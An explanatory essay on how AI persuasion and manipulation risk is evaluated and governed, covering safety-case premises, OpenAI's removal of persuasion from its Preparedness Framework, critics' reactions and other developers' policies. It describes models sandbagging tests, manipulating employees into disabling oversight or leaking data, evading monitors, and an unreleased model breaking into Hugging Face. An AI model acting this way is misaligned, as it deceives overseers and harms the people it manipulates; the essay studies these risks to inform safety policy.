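| 2. A model that could succeed with an employee would also succeed in the tests. | No. Most tests are short chats between strangers, while a real attempt could build on months of shared work. |
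| 3. The participants are at least as easy to persuade as employees. | Unknown. Employees know more about AI but may also rely on the model and trust it. |
| 4. The model did its best. | Partly. Developers can remove refusals and train the model to persuade, but can't reliably rule out deliberate failure. |
| 5. It succeeded in fewer than 0.1% of attempts, with 99% confidence. | No. Success rates for harmless requests are far higher, and there are no comparable figures for serious ones. |
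| 6. It will make few enough attempts for that rate to be acceptable. | It depends on use. Over 1,000 independent attempts, a 0.1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success. |
| 7. New tools, prompts or training won't make it much more persuasive before the next test. | No. Training has already made a small open model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. |

The argument fails if any premise fails, and premise 2 is the weakest. When Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in July 2025, nobody had tested whether a model could manipulate people into disabling oversight or handing over sensitive data. They thought then-current systems probably couldn't carry out advanced attacks, so developers could still rely on that inability. The later romance-scam experiment and contests with experts don't show that a model could turn an employee against her company, but they leave much less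 reason to assume it couldn't.

Premise 4 is hard to establish because a model may recognise a test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They can look for it by adding random noise to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model that lacks the ability should get gradually worse, while one that is sandbagging may improve at first because the noise disrupts its effort to fail. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that no existing method gives full assurance. They also point out that a model hiding its abilities from its testers is already manipulating people.

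A developer could instead argue indirectly that the model lacks a skill manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest three such skills: awareness of its own situation, long-term planning, and an understanding of what other people believe and want. They consider this argument weaker because it depends on knowing every skill that matters, and because strength in one skill may make up for weakness in another. A phishing email, for example, needs little long-term planning.

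*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a checklist of errors in arguments that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks, and several apply to persuasion. A developer might reason in a circle by assuming that AI can't build relationships, running only ten-minute tests for that reason, and then citing the results as evidence that it can't. A developer might also use "not persuasive" to mean that a model didn't change opinions in a test, and then, in the conclusion, to mean that it can't get people to act. The petition experiments showed that the second doesn't follow from the first. The checklist also covers whether similar tests have underestimated an ability before, and the two percentiles for GPT-4o suggest that argument ratings may have done so.

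A developer could concede that its model is persuasive but argue that customers couldn't use it for mass persuasion because too few people would listen. Current evidence supports this argument better than any claim that the model can't persuade people, at least for texting campaigns and fake accounts. But the argument depends on customers' reach, which could grow even if the model stays the same, for instance if voters get used to discussing politics with campaign chatbots. It also doesn't apply to the developer's own chatbot if millions of people already use it.

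## Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion, and what do other developers do?

Between December 2023 and April 2025, a high enough persuasion rating would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside hacking, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A tracked category is a type of capability that a developer commits to test for before release, with thresholds that trigger safeguards.

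### Levels of persuasion in the 2023 framework

OpenAI defined each level by how strong a form of human persuasion a model could match. Strong persuasion usually takes people a lot of work, such as holding a one-to-one conversation or making a polished podcast. OpenAI was concerned that a model could produce anything up to its level at almost no cost.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
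|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Like typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
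| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI planned to rate each model's risk with and without safeguards. With safeguards, the risk had to be medium or lower before OpenAI could release the model, and high or lower before OpenAI could develop it further. If the risk was high without safeguards, OpenAI also had to tighten security to guard against theft of the model. The persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access).

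OpenAI published no persuasion rating above medium. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o was borderline medium for persuasion before safeguards and low in the other three categories. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model. In February 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion, the same rating it had given o1, o3-mini and deep research.

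These ratings are a poor measure of progress, because "medium" covered everything from the persuasiveness of an ordinary op-ed to just below that of a national leader. By 2026, AI had clearly passed one of OpenAI's examples of medium. In the contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues, it changed opinions far more than unprepared members of the public did.

It is less clear whether those models would have counted as high. OpenAI never said who qualifies as a country-wide change agent. A famous campaigner's influence comes partly from reputation and reach, which a chatbot's text doesn't have. But OpenAI's definition was about how persuasive the content is, and none of the human persuaders in the contests, including world-champion debaters, did better than the AI's average. On that reading, the frontier models of 2026 might well have been rated high, in which case OpenAI would have had to bring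 the rating down with safeguards before releasing them.

### Could a test have shown that a model was critical?

A model at the critical level would have to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. None of OpenAI's tests fully measured this. Its argument ratings didn't involve any action. In MakeMePay, the victim did give money away, but the victim was a model, GPT-4o, and the money was imaginary.

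Testing whether a model can persuade "almost anyone" would take few participants. If the phrase means at least 95% of people, a model that succeeded with 59 out of 59 randomly chosen people would meet the standard with 95% confidence. But researchers can't ethically talk people into something that seriously harms them, and if the request is harmless, even a perfect success rate doesn't show that the model could get people to act against their interests.

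It is easier to show that a model is below the critical level, because that level means persuading almost anyone, and it is enough to show that many people resist. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, fewer than half of the volunteers installed a harmless app after a week of friendly messages from an AI. A system with that success rate on an easy request is probably far from able to convince almost anyone to harm themselves.

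That inference depends on how hard the testers tried. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, and it reported using custom training "where relevant" on GPT-4o. But Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, writes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that OpenAI ignored the promise about fine-tuning. If that is true of the persuasion tests, the medium ratings could have been too low.

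The critical level was also poorly suited to warning of the risk to particular people. A model that could turn one in ten officials against their employer would be very dangerous, but it would fall far short of the critical level, which required the ability to convince almost anyone. It might not have reached the high level either, because OpenAI described that level in terms of influence over a whole country.

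### What changed in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also created five research categories for capabilities that don't meet its criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

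Persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It did not say which criteria persuasion fails or claim that laboratory persuasion tests are invalid.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement accompanying the framework, OpenAI says it will instead rely on its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and keep investigating misuse, including influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI says it continues to study its models' persuasive and relational abilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. It also says it supports state legislation and an industry body, C2PA, that promote ways to record where content came from.

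These measures mostly deal with customers who break the rules and with content whose origin is hidden. Knowing the origin may not make people much harder to persuade in a conversation. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put an "AI-generated" label on a campaign's chatbot, it persuaded people about as much as it did without the label.

The 2023 category also covered deception and social engineering, and the new framework keeps parts of both. Its description of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering where a task needs it, and its description of undermining safeguards includes deception. OpenAI therefore still treats influence over people as a possible step towards severe harm, but it no longer rates a model's persuasive ability separately.

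### Which criteria does persuasion fail?

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. Such paths are easy to describe for persuasion. An AI could talk a laboratory worker into handing over a dangerous virus, or an engineer into switching off a safeguard. The path from mass persuasion to severe harm is longer. An AI might help an extremist party win an election, but any deaths would depend on what the party then did and on many other people's decisions.

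The severity test is harder for persuasion to meet, partly because OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes a stolen election unless it leads to mass casualties or enormous economic losses. Fraud could reach the financial threshold only on a huge scale, such as 20 million victims losing $10,000 each, or $200 billion in total. Persuasion most clearly qualifies when the person persuaded controls something very dangerous.

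OpenAI counts a harm as net new if nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools available in 2021. Propaganda and fraud existed long before then, but nobody could hold thousands of skilled conversations at once for a few cents each. A 14-minute conversation with a person paid £12 an hour costs £2.80. Persuasion probably meets this criterion, provided the low cost leads to harm that older methods couldn't cause.

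The evidence is much less favourable on measurability. OpenAI wants evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and existing persuasion tests don't do that. Opinion scores are a poor guide to what people will do, or to what a model could do to one chosen person over several months. Of the five criteria, measurability probably gives the best reason not to set a threshold now. But the lack of good tests is also a reason to do more research, and OpenAI created its research categories partly for capabilities it cannot yet measure rigorously.

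Under OpenAI's criteria, a risk is instantaneous or irremediable if people feel the harm at once or if nobody has a feasible way to repair it. OpenAI says Meta's safety framework helped inform these criteria. Ordinary changes of opinion don't seem to qualify. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of AI's effect on political opinions had faded months later, and Costello and colleagues reversed false beliefs with a second conversation. Actions can be harder to reverse, because a victim may never recover a bank transfer, and an election winner can hold power for years.

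Persuasion in general therefore fails at least the measurability criterion, and most political persuasion probably fails the severity and irreversibility criteria too. Manipulation of people with access to dangerous things fits the criteria better, but nobody has a good test for it.

### Reactions to the removal

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the most detailed case against the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), he accepts that society has to deal with many effects of persuasive AI. But he argues that no societal response could cope with a model at the old critical level, and that OpenAI should not leave models at the high level for others to handle either. He also thinks a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems.

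Mowshowitz found only one criterion that could technically exclude persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He understands the reason for it, since a developer can wait to act if people can deal with a harm after it starts. But he objects that persuasion could stop people from responding. People under the influence of a very persuasive AI might not want to stop it, and the AI could convince them, and perhaps other AI systems, that it wasn't especially persuasive.

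This is a good objection to treating all persuasion as reversible, but it applies to models far more persuasive than any in the experiments so far. Even if OpenAI had kept persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025, it would still have needed a test that could distinguish a skilled debater from a system that people cannot resist. Mowshowitz's case is stronger against OpenAI's decision not to make persuasion even a research category, for which it gave no separate reason.

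Stein-Perlman says the removal "seems right". He is not very worried about AI changing people's views, which he says was OpenAI's focus, but he is somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. His position fits the evidence better than a general defence of the removal would, because the experiments give some reason to be calm about mass persuasion but much less about an AI that deceives someone it works with.

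Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported other views in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, an article for *Fortune*. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who was not authorised to speak publicly, found it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and its risk is less clearly defined than that of a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, saying OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its usage rules.

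Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other research organisations, called the new framework an example of the technology sector's "hubris". She said OpenAI had ignored context and that persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. A chatbot that badly harmed a few hundred vulnerable users would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, however serious the harm to each of them. OpenAI says in the framework that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

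Oren Etzioni, who founded TrueMedia, which offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought OpenAI was making a mistake by downgrading deception while models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether the company was just pursuing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing it.

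The timing somewhat supports Bogen's concern, because OpenAI dropped the category about 14 months before Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had beaten expert persuaders. But the timing doesn't establish a motive. OpenAI had rated every model medium, and had already written in February 2025 that its approach to persuasion needed rethinking.

### Harmful manipulation in OpenAI's second framework

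OpenAI published another safety framework on 28 May 2026, which does cover manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). It explains how the company meets new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar for severe harm. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The framework's four risk categories are cyber offence, CBRN (the four kinds of weapons OpenAI tracked in 2023), loss of control and harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as risk from the "strategic distortion of human behavior". OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence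 operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy.

OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three categories. In cyber offence, for example, a model reaches the second tier if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. The entry for harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but says it is still at an early stage in working out how to assess manipulation.

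OpenAI also says that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing models beforehand. There is a good argument for this in the case of influence operations, because a laboratory test cannot show whether a fake account will find an audience. OpenAI's investigators have traced how far real operations spread, and they can ban the accounts involved.

However, monitoring starts only after people have access to the model, and OpenAI can't monitor people who run downloadable models on their own computers. It also works best against coordinated campaigns, which leave patterns across many accounts. A single user who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot, or a single victim of a patient fraudster, may leave no such pattern.

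Monitoring customers also can't protect OpenAI's own staff from a model they are still testing. The company covers some of that risk under loss of control, where a model reaches the second tier if it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. But the tiers don't mention persuading an engineer to switch off a monitoring system, which is a different skill from hiding from it.

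No test score in the framework would therefore mark a model as too manipulative to release. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it has not said what level of manipulation risk would be unacceptable.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines a critical capability level as the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

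This threshold differs from OpenAI's old ones in useful ways. It concerns manipulation rather than persuasion in general, covers behaviour as well as beliefs, and allows for influence that builds up over a series of interactions. Google DeepMind says the threshold builds on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

If a model reached the critical level, Google DeepMind would review a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before releasing it. But the published definition of the level has no numbers, so outsiders can't tell which results would meet it. In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro changed far more minds than written cards did, but the money people divided was imaginary. Google DeepMind concluded in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model had not reached the critical level.

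Anthropic studied persuasion early but did not turn its results into a threshold. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Mowshowitz observed in 2025 that similar frameworks at other companies also left persuasion out. Anthropic's usage rules ban influence operations, so the evidence that would lead it to act is misuse by a customer, as at OpenAI.

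The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that builds its own models, uses persuasion scores to classify risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into a green zone for routine release, a yellow zone for controlled release with stronger safeguards, and a red zone for suspending development or release. It puts most models in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively. GPT-4o, for example, succeeded in 43.5% of its attempts to persuade people.

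The same researchers found that more capable models got lower safety scores for persuasion. This would follow almost automatically if the scoring method treated successful persuasion as a sign of danger. A model that persuades people with accurate evidence would then score as less safe than one that argues badly. A test of harmful manipulation also has to measure how the model persuades people. Akbulut and colleagues tried to do this by counting manipulative tactics.

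### The EU's code of practice

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament objected that a draft of the code no longer required companies to test models for their potential to spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and made this testing voluntary instead.

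The final code, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories have to assess for their most advanced models. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of decision-makers in high-stakes positions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This definition is broader than the examples in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which are all campaigns aimed at the public. An AI that manipulated a single minister or bank executive could meet it.

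Under the code, signatories must define measurable risk tiers for the four named risks, including at least one tier above the model's current level. A model that reaches a tier its developer considers unacceptable needs more safeguards before release. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of how it meets the code, but the framework has no measurable tier for manipulation. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the code, would have to decide whether monitoring after release is an adequate substitute.

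The code lets each company choose its own tiers, so two developers could get the same test result and respond differently. The table compares what would lead to action under each policy.

| Policy | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation | Evidence that would trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 framework | Four levels of persuasion | A high rating, which blocks release until safeguards reduce it to medium |
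| OpenAI, 2025 framework | None | No persuasion result |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Harmful manipulation, without tiers | Mainly misuse found after release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One critical level for harmful manipulation | Evidence that misuse could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm |
| Anthropic, October 2024 policy | Recognised as a risk, with no threshold | No test result; misuse by customers |
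| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Green, yellow and red zones | Persuasion scores that put a model in the yellow or red zone |
| EU code of practice | One of four named risks | A model reaching a tier that its developer considers unacceptable |

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in August 2026 because the model might have reached the critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra was its first model at that level and needed stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's current framework, no persuasion result could trigger the same process.

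That could change. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. The Astra finding and an unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, prompted the rewrite. Both events concern hacking, so they give no particular reason to expect that OpenAI will track persuasion again.
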